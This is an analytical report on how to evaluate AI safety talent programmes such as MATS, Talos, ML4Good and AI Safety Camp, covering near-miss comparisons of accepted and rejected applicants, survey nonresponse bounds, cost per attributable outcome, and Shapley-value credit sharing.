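Careers are easier to track than private advice to officials, because most people list their jobs online. Training programmes also reject many applicants who closely resemble the ones they accept, so they could run a near-miss comparison, which compares the later careers of applicants who were narrowly accepted with those of applicants who were narrowly rejected.

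### What the programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, checking each figure against the programme's own pages. The programmes included MATS, the London course provider BlueDot Impact, and Talos, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Brussels.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
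| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the main figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on its participants' own estimates. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define the term or say how many graduates the percentage was based on. Several programmes gave different figures for the same measure in different places.

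Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, and doesn't aim for every placement to be counterfactual. He added that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has studied MATS in detail but hasn't published the results. He also opposed choosing fellows at random to measure the effect, arguing that AI may match human abilities within a few years and that the mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows.

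This is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but a near-miss comparison can use people who applied years ago, so no mentor has to accept anybody new. It can also measure acceleration by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

### Talos

Training for Good, which started the Talos fellowship, described it in a job advert as eight weeks of training, a week in Brussels and a six-month placement at a think-tank. Talos Network, which now runs it, says in an appeal for donations that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety" between 2022 and 2025.

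The appeal doesn't explain which jobs count. Talos pays about €20,000 for each placement, and the hosts include Pour Demain, SaferAI and The Future Society. If the 58 include alumni whose only relevant job was a placement, Talos is partly counting jobs it paid for. The appeal also mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people, so the 83 may leave out recent fellows who haven't yet had time to find work.

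Even if all 58 are in permanent jobs, there are two reasons why the impact could be smaller. Some fellows would have entered the field anyway, and some of the posts would otherwise have gone to equally good people. If $N$ is the number of placements, $a$ the share who would have entered anyway and $d$ the share of the remaining posts lost to displacement, the number of additional people is

$$N(1-a)(1-d).$$

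Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the 58 would have entered anyway, which leaves about 35. If equally good people would have filled half of those posts, about 17 remain. Nobody has measured either share. If the first were 20% and the second 25%, the result would be about 35, and if they were 60% and 75%, it would be about 6.

A commenter on the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk than the people employers would have hired instead. Talos's best evidence on this is a 2025 survey of hiring needs by 80,000 Hours, which Talos says ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. Employers know more than alumni about who else applied, so their opinion is better evidence than a fellow's guess. But an employer can rate a programme highly and still have had a good second choice for every post. Some employers may also have received free staff from Talos,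 which would make them grateful. It would be more useful to ask employers what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied.

The audit found only one organisation that had come close to answering this. 80,000 Hours noted that employers hadn't otherwise been considering 15 of the people it placed through headhunting. That rules out the simplest kind of displacement, in which the employer would have hired the same person anyway, but the employer might still have found someone just as good.

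Displacement probably varies by type of work. Zurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, more than the whole field employs. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Christopher Clay argued that the field has a greater shortage of people who can run organisations and do advocacy than of researchers. If he is right, $d$ will be high for programmes that train junior researchers and low for those that train experienced managers. Talos planned to start a programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience, and said these people would not otherwise enter the field. This is plausible for someone halfway through another career, but Talos lists the value of senior fellows among its untested assumptions.

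In its advert from late 2023, Training for Good said it was conducting an external evaluation of the Talos fellowship and hoped to publish it in early 2024. The evaluation doesn't seem to have appeared, and the 2026 audit found no impact report of any kind from Talos. Training for Good had already decided to run two cohorts a year because early indicators suggested that the programme was working, so the evaluation would have come too late to affect the biggest decision it could have informed.

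### ML4Good

ML4Good runs eight- to ten-day residential bootcamps on AI safety. It started in France in 2022, in the AI unit of an association called EffiSciences, which later became CeSIA. The audit didn't cover ML4Good.

ML4Good's costs are unusually clear. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked there, told Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp cost about €30,000 on average. The cheapest had cost €22,000 for 20 participants and another about €40,000 for 26, or roughly €1,100 to €1,500 per person. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* records a grant of $140,382, enough for about four average camps.

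These figures may not include the two full-time staff. If each cost €50,000 a year (an invented figure) and they ran the 12 camps that Oliveira said were planned for that year, they would add about €8,300 to the cost of each camp, raising the cost per participant from €1,500 to about €1,900.

The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. jack s, commenting for ML4Good, said the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before sending the survey, though not before running the camps. The assessment has no comparison group, so its cost per outcome can't show how many alumni would have reached the same jobs without a bootcamp. ML4Good hopes to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

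What alumni would have done without training matters a lot for ML4Good because of how it selects participants. It invites about 40 of 130 to 150 applicants to a short interview and accepts about 20. According to Oliveira, the interviewers care more about motivation and future plans than technical background. Someone who already plans to work on AI safety is a good person to train, but is also more likely to have entered the field without training.

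The same problem affects the case for running bootcamps. EffiSciences also tried hackathons, talks and online courses, and concluded that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit full-time. But people who will give up ten days for a bootcamp are probably already more committed than people who come to an evening talk, so some of the difference in results would exist even if none of the activities changed anyone's mind.

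ML4Good has published lists of its alumni's employers. *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, another of its job adverts, lists the EU's AI Office, CeSIA and SaferAI, along with internships at research groups such as Redwood Research in California. These lists give no numbers, so they can't show whether such jobs are typical. CeSIA is also weak evidence of the programme's impact because it could have met the same people through its university courses.

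ML4Good says that participants in its first camp outside Europe, in Brazil, "created and reactivated" four AI safety groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil. A new group is stronger evidence of the camp's impact than a revived one, whose members might have started meeting again anyway, but ML4Good doesn't say which groups were new. At least one of the four probably lasted, since ML4Good later ran a bootcamp for Latin Americans with AI Safety Colombia. It would be useful to know how many were still meeting two years later, and whether any of their members now work in the field.

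The published figures for Asia still cover plans and enrolment. ML4Good intended to expand into Southeast Asia, and CeSIA said that AI Safety India would start a course in mid-2025.

### People who do several fellowships

If two programmes train the same person, both can claim the career that follows. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes to find out, among other things, how often this happens. His results, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, include these programmes:

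| Programme | Fellows in the data | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 11 | 12 |
| ERA (Cambridge) | 84 | 25 (29.8%) | 8 | 17 |
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 | 15 |
| GovAI | 118 | 24 (20.3%) | 15 | 12 |
| All nine | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 | 72 |

Nearly a third of the Talos fellows had done at least one other fellowship, and seven people had moved directly between Talos and GovAI. If each programme reported its successes in full and a funder added them up, the total would count these people twice. Clay thinks people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, so the true overlap is probably higher.

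The 11 people who came to Talos from another programme (18% of the 62) were already trying to enter the field, so their later jobs are weak evidence that Talos brought them in. The 12 who did another fellowship after Talos hadn't necessarily found a permanent job. Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of all fellows went on to another programme. A commenter replied that a fellowship provides a few months of funding and mentoring for a career change, and some people need six months instead of three.

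Clay also estimated that about 80% of fellows still worked in AI safety. He calls this figure a rough indication because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. It includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. He estimated that about 4.5% of fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A safety funder might count this as negative impact if some of them build more capable models and would not have got those jobs without a fellowship.

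### Alumni who don't reply

Surveys of alumni have a similar weakness, because people with good news are more likely to reply. It is possible to calculate how much this could matter without knowing anything about the missing people. If a share $r$ of alumni reply and a share $p$ of those are working in the field, the true share $P$ must satisfy

$$rp \;\le\; P \;\le\; rp + (1-r).$$

The lower bound assumes that nobody who failed to reply works in the field, and the upper bound assumes that all of them do.

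In 2024, MATS, a hub programme, surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who responded (46%), 78% were working on AI alignment or control, or doing independent alignment research. From the survey alone, the share of all alumni doing such work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The lower bound (0.46 × 0.78) assumes that none of the non-respondents were doing it, and the upper bound (36% + 54%) assumes that all of them were.

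The same report's published statistics show 1.4% of respondents, or one person, working on AI capabilities. In an erratum, MATS listed three such alumni and explained that two had answered too late to be counted. Three people are too few to prove a pattern, but alumni who leave the intended path may well be slower to reply, so surveys with missing responses may undercount them.

The easiest remedy is to look up some of the people who didn't reply. Suppose an evaluator picked 20 of the roughly 84 missing MATS alumni at random, searched for them online and found that 10 worked in the field. The estimated share in the field would be 36% plus half of 54%, or 63%. This estimate would have a wide margin of error, but it would be much better than one that assumed the missing alumni resemble those who replied. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp cautiously used the lower bound as one of its estimates.

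Programmes can also make replying a condition of payment. According to the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, an American summer programme got a 100% response rate by withholding the stipend until students confirmed that they had completed an anonymous survey. This works at the end of a course but not 18 months later, when no stipend is left to withhold. ML4Good asks participants to agree in advance to follow-up surveys, though they don't sign anything.

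Surveys also require alumni to guess what would have happened without the programme, a problem that more replies wouldn't fix. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents who had published said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure would be weaker evidence of the programme's impact if most of them had answered "possibly". About 30% also said that they would have taken part without a stipend. The audit's author suggested that people this motivated would probably have found another way in, although they might still have lacked a mentor or a work visa.

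A later MATS survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they are mostly engaged and successful alumni. The written summary gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more, while the table by cohort gives figures between 83% and 100%. A funder comparing MATS with Talos could get a different result depending on which figure it used.

### How to run a near-miss comparison

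A near-miss comparison avoids asking alumni to imagine another life, because the rejected applicants have lived it. It takes six steps.

1. Decide what counts as success, and publish the definition before anybody looks at the data. The obvious choice is full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Collect the application scores from past rounds and find the cutoff, which is the score that separated acceptance from rejection.
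3. Choose the people closest to the cutoff on each side, for example the last ten accepted and the first ten rejected.
4. Get permission to use their data.
5. Find out what they are doing now, mostly from public profiles. Whoever judges whether a job counts shouldn't know who got in, so somebody else has to remove the programme's name from the profiles first.
6. Compare the two groups, and pool the results with those of other cohorts or programmes.

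Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff works only if they are similar, and there is some evidence that they are. In a retrospective assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers, one senior researcher gave an initial and a later rating of how promising each one was. The ratings changed little on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, so a half-point gap between two applicants doesn't mean much. Sociologists have used the same design to study Dutch research grants for early-career scientists. Applicants just above the cutoff received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it.

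On its application form, ML4Good asks people to agree to the storage of their data so that it can process and evaluate their applications. Studying their careers is a different purpose, so a programme would need to ask alumni for permission again or document another legal basis. For future rounds, an extra tick-box on the form would be enough.

Some rejected applicants will get in later, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. Suppose everybody in the accepted group attends, and a quarter of the rejected group attends in a later round. If 60% of the accepted group and 45% of the rejected group end up in the field, the effect of attending is

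$$\frac{0.60 - 0.45}{1 - 0.25} = 0.20.$$

Rejected applicants who go to a different programme need no such correction. Without Talos, some of its fellows would have gone to GovAI, so attending another programme is part of the baseline.

The most serious practical objection is that cohorts are small. Suppose a programme raises the chance of working in the field from 40% to 60%. With ten people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 43 percentage points, so a single cohort would show almost nothing. Detecting the effect reliably (with 80% power at the 5% level) takes about 95 people in each group.

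A Talos cohort is too small to compare the careers of narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants, but ML4Good could do so within a year or so. Each camp rejects about 20 of the people it interviews, so ten camps would supply about 100 near-misses and 100 narrowly accepted participants. Pooling different programmes would be faster, but the result would be an average, which could hide a weak programme's results.

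The evaluator also has to find the right cutoff. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, and roughly 600 reached the last stage based on their scores on a standard formula. Mentors then ranked their own applicants, and about 120 people got offers. The useful comparison is between the last person each mentor accepted and the first on that mentor's waiting list, which gives at most one pair for each of the roughly 100 mentors. Comparing people on either side of 600th place would be useless, because hardly anybody ranked that low is likely to have got an offer.

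Some programmes have no fixed number of places. A commenter who works with ML4Good said that if only 15 applicants pass an absolute bar, it may run a camp for 15 even when there is room for 25. The method still works, since the commenter agreed that the 15th and 16th applicants are probably much alike. It would be unreliable if assessors decided whom they wanted and then adjusted the scores to fit, and an unusual cluster of scores just above the bar would be a warning sign of this.

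The same commenter's deeper objection was that a near-miss comparison measures the effect only on those who barely got in, whereas ML4Good expects the best three people at a camp to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar point, the audit's author answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. A near-miss comparison can help a funder decide whether to pay for 25 places instead of 20, but it is weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist. An evaluator could learn about the top applicants by comparing those who attended with those who were offered a place but had to turn it down, though some will have declined for a better offer.

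A near-miss comparison can also exaggerate the benefit to the field. Suppose 20 equally good candidates, half accepted by a programme and half rejected, compete for ten jobs. Without the programme, each half would get five. If having the programme on a CV shifts three jobs to the accepted group, that group gets eight and the rejected group two. Their employment rates then differ by 60 percentage points, but the field gains ten people either way.

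In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 people said that the programme had improved their skills, 30 said that it had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Better skills add something to the field, whereas a better CV may only change who gets hired. A better CV can still save employers time by showing them whom to interview, and evaluators could ask employers whether it does.

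### Alumni who move to a hub

Talos includes people at UK AISI in London among its successes, and ML4Good names the institute first among its alumni's employers. Whether these people count as successes depends on what a funder wants. A funder who wants more people working on AI safety anywhere would value a researcher from Lyon as much in London as in Paris, but a move to London could be a loss for a funder who wants France to have its own experts.

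Suppose that 50 of a programme's alumni work in the field, 30 in their own region and 20 in a hub, and that without the programme 25 would have worked in the region and 5 in a hub. The programme has added 20 people to the field but only 5 to the region. If 35 would have worked in the region without it, and still 5 in a hub, the field has gained 10 people but the region has lost 5.

ML4Good says on its 2026 application form that its bootcamps are "intended to serve the world region in which they are located", partly to build local connections. The groups that started or revived after the Brazil camp fit this aim better than jobs in London do. ML4Good (2026) advertised four more camps in Europe for summer 2026. The EU's Erasmus+ programme, which has funded some of ML4Good's camps, presumably cares more about Europe than a private AI safety donor would.

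People who leave can also come back, or help from a distance. A Talos alumna at UK AISI may share test methods with the EU's AI Office, or return to Brussels in five years with experience she couldn't have gained there. An 18-month follow-up would miss this. Programmes could at least publish where their alumni work at 18 months and at five years, since they need the same profiles to count placements.

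## Cost per attributable outcome

If two programmes each bring ten people into the field and one costs five times as much, the cheaper one is the better use of money. Coefficient Giving judged career-advice and fellowship programmes in France, Sweden, Poland and other countries by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for their budget (*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026).

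Cost per attributable outcome is the full cost divided by the number of outcomes that would not have happened otherwise:

$$\frac{C}{n \times p}$$

The cost per attributable outcome is $C/(np)$, where $C$ is the full cost, $n$ is the number of outcomes and $p$ is the average probability that an outcome would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a camp costs €100,000 and ten of its alumni work in the field. It has spent €10,000 for each of those alumni, but if $p$ is 0.25, the cost per attributable outcome is €40,000. For careers, $p$ has to allow for alumni who would have entered the field anyway and for posts that someone equally good would have filled.

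### What counts as a cost

A small programme's accounts usually understate its cost because other people provide much of what it uses for free. Guides to costing aid projects include these contributions. *The Decisions Behind the Numbers*, from the nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), counts donated goods and volunteers' time at what they would normally cost. *Costing guidelines*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, also includes staff training and the value of participants' time.

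Mentors' time is probably the largest omitted cost. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, as Ryan Kidd explained in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the audit of 17 programmes. Computing can be expensive too. In its advert for the winter 2027 programme, MATS (2026) offers technical participants $16,000 a month, apparently for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. If a camp in Manila got the same computing free from a hub laboratory, the cost wouldn't appear in the camp's accounts.

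Suppose a ten-week programme in Southeast Asia spends $60,000 in cash. Ten mentors in London and Berkeley each give two hours a week, worth $20,000 in total at $100 an hour. A laboratory supplies $15,000 of computing, a hub organisation handles the applications, which would otherwise have cost $10,000, and a university lends rooms worth $5,000. The full cost is $110,000, nearly twice the $60,000 in the programme's accounts.

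The cost estimate should include donated resources as well as the funder's own money if those resources had other uses. The mentors could have spent those 200 hours on their own research or on fellows somewhere else.

### What the posts pay

The usual argument that non-hub groups are good value is that their salaries are low, and job adverts are the best public evidence of this. The Berkeley figures below come from adverts for MATS's *Senior Research Manager* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*. The London figures come from the same MATS advert and from GovAI's adverts for a *Research Fellow* and a *Research Manager*. The Paris figures come from a CeSIA listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board and SaferAI's advert for a *Head of Policy*. The last column converts salaries at $1.34 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

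| Post | Place | Advertised salary | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, senior research manager | Berkeley | $160,000–200,000 | 160,000–200,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, governance manager | Berkeley | $120,000–230,000 | 120,000–230,000 |
| MATS, senior research manager | London | £105,000–130,000 | 141,000–174,000 |
| GovAI, research fellow | London | £80,000–100,000 | 107,000–134,000 |
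| GovAI, research manager | London | £71,000–93,000 | 95,000–125,000 |
| CeSIA, head of policy analysis | Paris or remote | €60,000–80,000 | 69,000–92,000 |
| SaferAI, head of policy | Paris | €50,000–65,000 | 58,000–75,000 |

The MATS post is the only one advertised in two places, and it pays about 13% less in London than in Berkeley. The other jobs differ in seniority and skills, so the comparisons are rough. CeSIA's head of policy analysis earns about a third less than a GovAI research fellow and less than half as much as the MATS manager in Berkeley.

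The CeSIA post's salary is a third lower than the GovAI fellow's, but its total cost to the employer is only a quarter lower. French employers pay social contributions worth roughly 40% of salary at this level, so the CeSIA post would cost about $113,000 a year at the middle of its range. The GovAI fellow would cost about $150,000, including national insurance and the 10% pension contribution that GovAI offers.

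Brussels is harder to assess. Pour Demain advertised posts there in August 2026 with a "competitive" salary and no figure. Talos funds placements at think-tanks, many of them in Brussels, at the equivalent of about €40,000 a year for junior people and €50,000 for senior ones, though the hosts may have further costs. Adverts for comparable posts in Manila, Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore do not seem to state the pay. Salaries in Singapore could be close to London's, and those in Manila are probably far lower, but no public evidence shows how much an Asian group saves.

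### When a cheaper group costs more

Halving salaries saves nothing per expected counterfactual outcome if the probability of that outcome is also half as large. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Hub group | Non-hub group, same probability | Non-hub group, half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | €800,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Other costs | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
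| Outcomes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability that each needed the group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attributable outcomes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per attributable outcome | €250,000 | €150,000 | €300,000 |

The hub group and the less effective non-hub group both spend €200,000 on salaries per attributable outcome. The non-hub group's total cost per outcome is higher because its other costs, such as travel and computing, didn't halve. It would match the hub group's at a probability of 0.24.

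The probability that an outcome would not have happened otherwise could also be higher outside the hubs, where fewer people are available to do the same work. CeSIA's accredited courses in France might be an example, whereas a new course in Berkeley would compete with several others. If the probability were 0.6, the non-hub group would spend €100,000 per attributable outcome.

Weaker work can also offset the savings from lower pay, and the formula doesn't account for this because it treats all outcomes as equal. A group that pays less may have to hire less experienced people. But lower pay doesn't always mean weaker work, since a policy analyst who knows the French ministries may be more useful to a Paris group than a better-paid researcher from California.

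Turnover is a bigger worry in cities where AI companies are hiring. Anthropic has advertised a policy job in Paris at €215,000 to €255,000, more than three times what CeSIA offers. If a new analyst needs six months to become useful, one who stays four years gives 3.5 useful years, or 88% of the time paid for, while one who leaves after 18 months gives one useful year, or 67%. Each useful year from the analyst who leaves early costs about 31% more. Competition may already be affecting CeSIA's salaries. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed what appears to be the same CeSIA policy post at €55,000 to €70,000 in May 2026 and at €60,000 to €80,000 by September.

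Mentors are the hardest people for a distant group to replace. Kidd said that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. A programme in Manila that relies on researchers in Berkeley has to work across a time difference of 15 or 16 hours or fly them in, and either way it uses some of the same scarce mentor time as MATS.

### AI Safety Camp

The fullest public attempt to calculate a cost per outcome is a 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Arb Research, a consultancy. The camp runs online, is open to people anywhere in the world, and puts participants into project teams, each with a research mentor. Its organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb published it while the camp was struggling to raise money.

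Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers only because of the camp. They surveyed all of the roughly 249 past participants, but only 24 replied. Four respondents thought the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment work, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Allowing for the people who didn't reply, as with the MATS survey, the share of all participants for whom the camp was pivotal could be anywhere from 1.6% to 92%, so the survey alone shows almost nothing.

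Arb also traced the publications of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Excluding camp projects and follow-on work, 21 participants had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected. Holton estimated with 70% confidence that the rate for future camps would be 5–10%.

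Arb based its cost estimate on the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants. The table gives the cost per new researcher.

| Annual budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb's summary gives a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which are its two middle estimates. Its optimistic estimate is $6,000 and its pessimistic estimate is $60,000. At the survey's minimum rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 on the smaller budget and $187,000 on the larger one.

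The 5–10% figure rests on only eight people out of 101, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A more serious problem is that the eight may already have been heading for the field, as Arb acknowledged. If half of them would have become researchers anyway, the cost per attributable researcher doubles.

Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-backed fund that has paid individuals to train in AI safety. These grants averaged $53,000 for a year, so the camp looked cheaper even assuming that every grant turned someone into a researcher who wouldn't otherwise have become one. But the grants cover living costs during training, which the camp's participants mostly pay themselves.

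If each of the 100 participants gives 100 hours, their time is worth $265,000 at the grants' rate of about $26.50 an hour. If the camp's budget doesn't already cover that time, the range in the table rises from $6,000–60,000 to about $32,500–113,000. The camp could still be better value, but the grants would no longer look clearly more expensive. Arb warned that grants and camps help people at different stages and are hard to compare directly.

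Arb declared a conflict of interest in the assessment because its two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Leech is also the report's example of a typical researcher among the respondents who called the camp pivotal. These connections are a reason to check the judgements about individual careers, but Arb published its least flattering estimates and enough detail for anyone to redo the arithmetic.

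Arb's evaluation doesn't show how much a country gains when someone there joins an online camp. The successful alumni it names include people at Apollo Research in London and Redwood Research in Berkeley. Some participants may have stayed where they were, but Arb didn't count them separately.

### What Talos's prices leave out

Talos Network tells donors that €20,000 pays for a six-month junior placement. This is the cost of one more placement, not the average cost of a fellow. Talos's projected budget for 2026 is €2.5 million, and its main fellowship takes about 50 people a year, so the average is about €50,000 per fellow. Even if all 50 got a junior placement and a €1,000 place at the Brussels summit, the total would be €1.05 million. The remaining €1.45 million must pay for things like staff, training, the alumni network and the new programme for senior people, but Talos doesn't publish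 a breakdown.

The average cost per fellow was higher in an earlier appeal. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad gave an annual budget of about $2.9 million for 35 to 40 new fellows, or roughly $72,500 to $83,000 each. An extra placement cost $18,000 at the time.

At Talos's 70% placement rate from earlier years, 50 fellows would lead to 35 people in the field, at a cost of about €71,000 each. Dividing by the unmeasured $p$ gives the cost per attributable person. The earlier illustrations for Talos alumni correspond to a $p$ of about 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, for a cost of about €119,000, €238,000 or €714,000. ML4Good's published cost per outcome needs the same correction.

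The €20,000 figure is still useful to a donor who wants to know what another donation would buy, provided Talos would otherwise leave a good fellow without a placement. If another funder would have paid for the placement, the figure is wrong, because the donation only frees that funder's money for something else. Talos says it wants new donors partly because government institutions may refuse fellows paid entirely by a single American funder. If that is true, a European donor could fund placements that the existing funder can't.

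### When several groups claim the same clause

Cost per outcome also depends on how much of an outcome each group claims. Suppose three groups each spend €100,000 on the same clause and each claims half of it, so that their claims add up to one and a half clauses. Each reports a cost of €200,000 per clause, although together they spend €300,000 to get one.

Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, warned that if five organisations were all necessary for an outcome and each took full credit, together they would claim 500% of it. In the comments, someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the charity rarely claims more than 30% of a career change, and usually assumes it only brought the change forward by six months to four years. These practices make it less likely that different organisations' claims add up to more than 100%, but don't rule it out.

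Another commenter said that Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, asked policy groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change and got answers like "40%". Asking when the change would have happened without them turned out to be more useful, because even a wrong answer to that question has a clear meaning.

According to *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, several groups can each have the full impact without paradox. If a clause needed three groups, removing any one would have lost the clause, so each group's counterfactual impact is 1. Adding the three figures is a mistake, because removing all the groups at once is a different comparison.

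A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a way of dividing credit so that the shares do add up. Imagine the groups joining the campaign one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each group changes the outcome when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of those changes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of groups, $S$ is the set of groups that joined before group $i$, and $v$ is 1 if the groups that have joined are enough to secure the clause and 0 otherwise.

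Suppose group A has access to the drafters and the clause passes only if A has the support of B or C. The groups can join in six possible orders. B secures the clause in ABC, and C does in ACB. A secures it in the other four (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA). A's Shapley value is therefore 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The table compares this case with two others.

| The clause passes if | Counterfactual impact of A, B, C | Shapley value of A, B, C |
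|---|---|---|
| All three groups support it | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two of them support it | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A and at least one other support it | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that organisations should maximise their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 in total, or each do separate work worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, so if they maximise it, they all join and produce 100 instead of 200. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 alone, so maximising that would lead them to work separately.

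Critics gave a counterexample in the discussion of *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. Suppose a $2 contribution would make a project worth $1 billion succeed, and the donor's share of the credit is one billionth. That share is worth $1, so a donor who decided by it would let the project fail. Supporters of Shapley values replied that a proper calculation would subtract what everyone else's contributions could have achieved elsewhere. I think the critics are right about a single grant when the other groups have already committed. A funder who pays for all three groups should instead compare their joint cost with their joint effect, which avoids dividing the credit.

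Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. In Sempere's invented example, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring 500,000 more people to a government's vaccination clinics. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets half the credit and its cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to 1/11 and its cost rises to $2.20. For the Code of Practice, an evaluator would have to decide whether the Commission, the chairs and each government were participants. If all of them were, CeSIA's share of any clause would be tiny, whatever it did.

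The calculation also needs a baseline for every possible combination of participating groups. Evaluators struggle to estimate even one baseline, and three groups require eight while ten require 1,024.

### Rare successes in policy work

Cost per outcome makes most sense when a group has many similar outcomes. Policy groups often have none for years and then one large success. Suppose twenty groups each spend €300,000 on a campaign, and each campaign has a 5% chance of securing a clause that would not otherwise have passed. On average, the twenty campaigns would secure one clause for €6 million in total.

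There is a 36% chance that none of the campaigns succeeds, a 38% chance that exactly one does and a 26% chance that two or more do. The measured cost per clause would be infinite, €6 million, or €3 million or less, respectively, although the campaigns were equally good in every case. If a campaign succeeds and reports only its own spending, its cost per clause will seem to be €300,000, a twentieth of the real average.

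It is more useful to estimate the probability before the campaign and ask whether the clause is worth the implied price. At a 5% chance, a €300,000 campaign is worthwhile only if the clause is worth at least €6 million to the funder, and at 1%, at least €30 million. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, so the implied price will often be uncertain by a factor of five. Clauses also differ in value far more than junior research posts do.

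Choosing between two groups that want the same clause is easier, because its value is the same for both. If a Brussels group would charge €150,000 and a London group €300,000, the London group is the better buy only if it is more than twice as likely to get the clause adopted when it otherwise wouldn't be. Officials who have worked with both groups may be able to judge that, even if they couldn't put a probability on either.

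## Funders' evaluations and grantees' own reports

Funders have to judge a group's prospects before every grant, and they see things that outsiders don't, such as budgets, references and unsuccessful applications. An evaluator could start from funders' reasoning if they published it, but they publish very little. Most of what is public about small European and Asian groups comes from the groups themselves.

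### What the main funders publish

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists its grants online. *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (Open Philanthropy, 2025), the entry for the bootcamps that started in France, gives the amount (£114,504), the month and one sentence on the purpose, which was to help people early in their careers learn about machine learning and AI alignment. It also mentions earlier support from May 2024. A second grant eight months later suggests that the funder was satisfied with the first, but the entry includes no results and no estimate of what participants would otherwise have done.

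The funder has published criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and value for money. It weighs them "holistically", so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted in a given decision.

Coefficient Giving probably knows more than it publishes. In the comments on the audit of talent programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS mentioned the funder's unpublished investigations into MATS and said he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He was guessing, and a grantee receiving $140,000 may not count as large. There is no public sign that Coefficient Giving has investigated any of the six non-hub groups in this report in this way.

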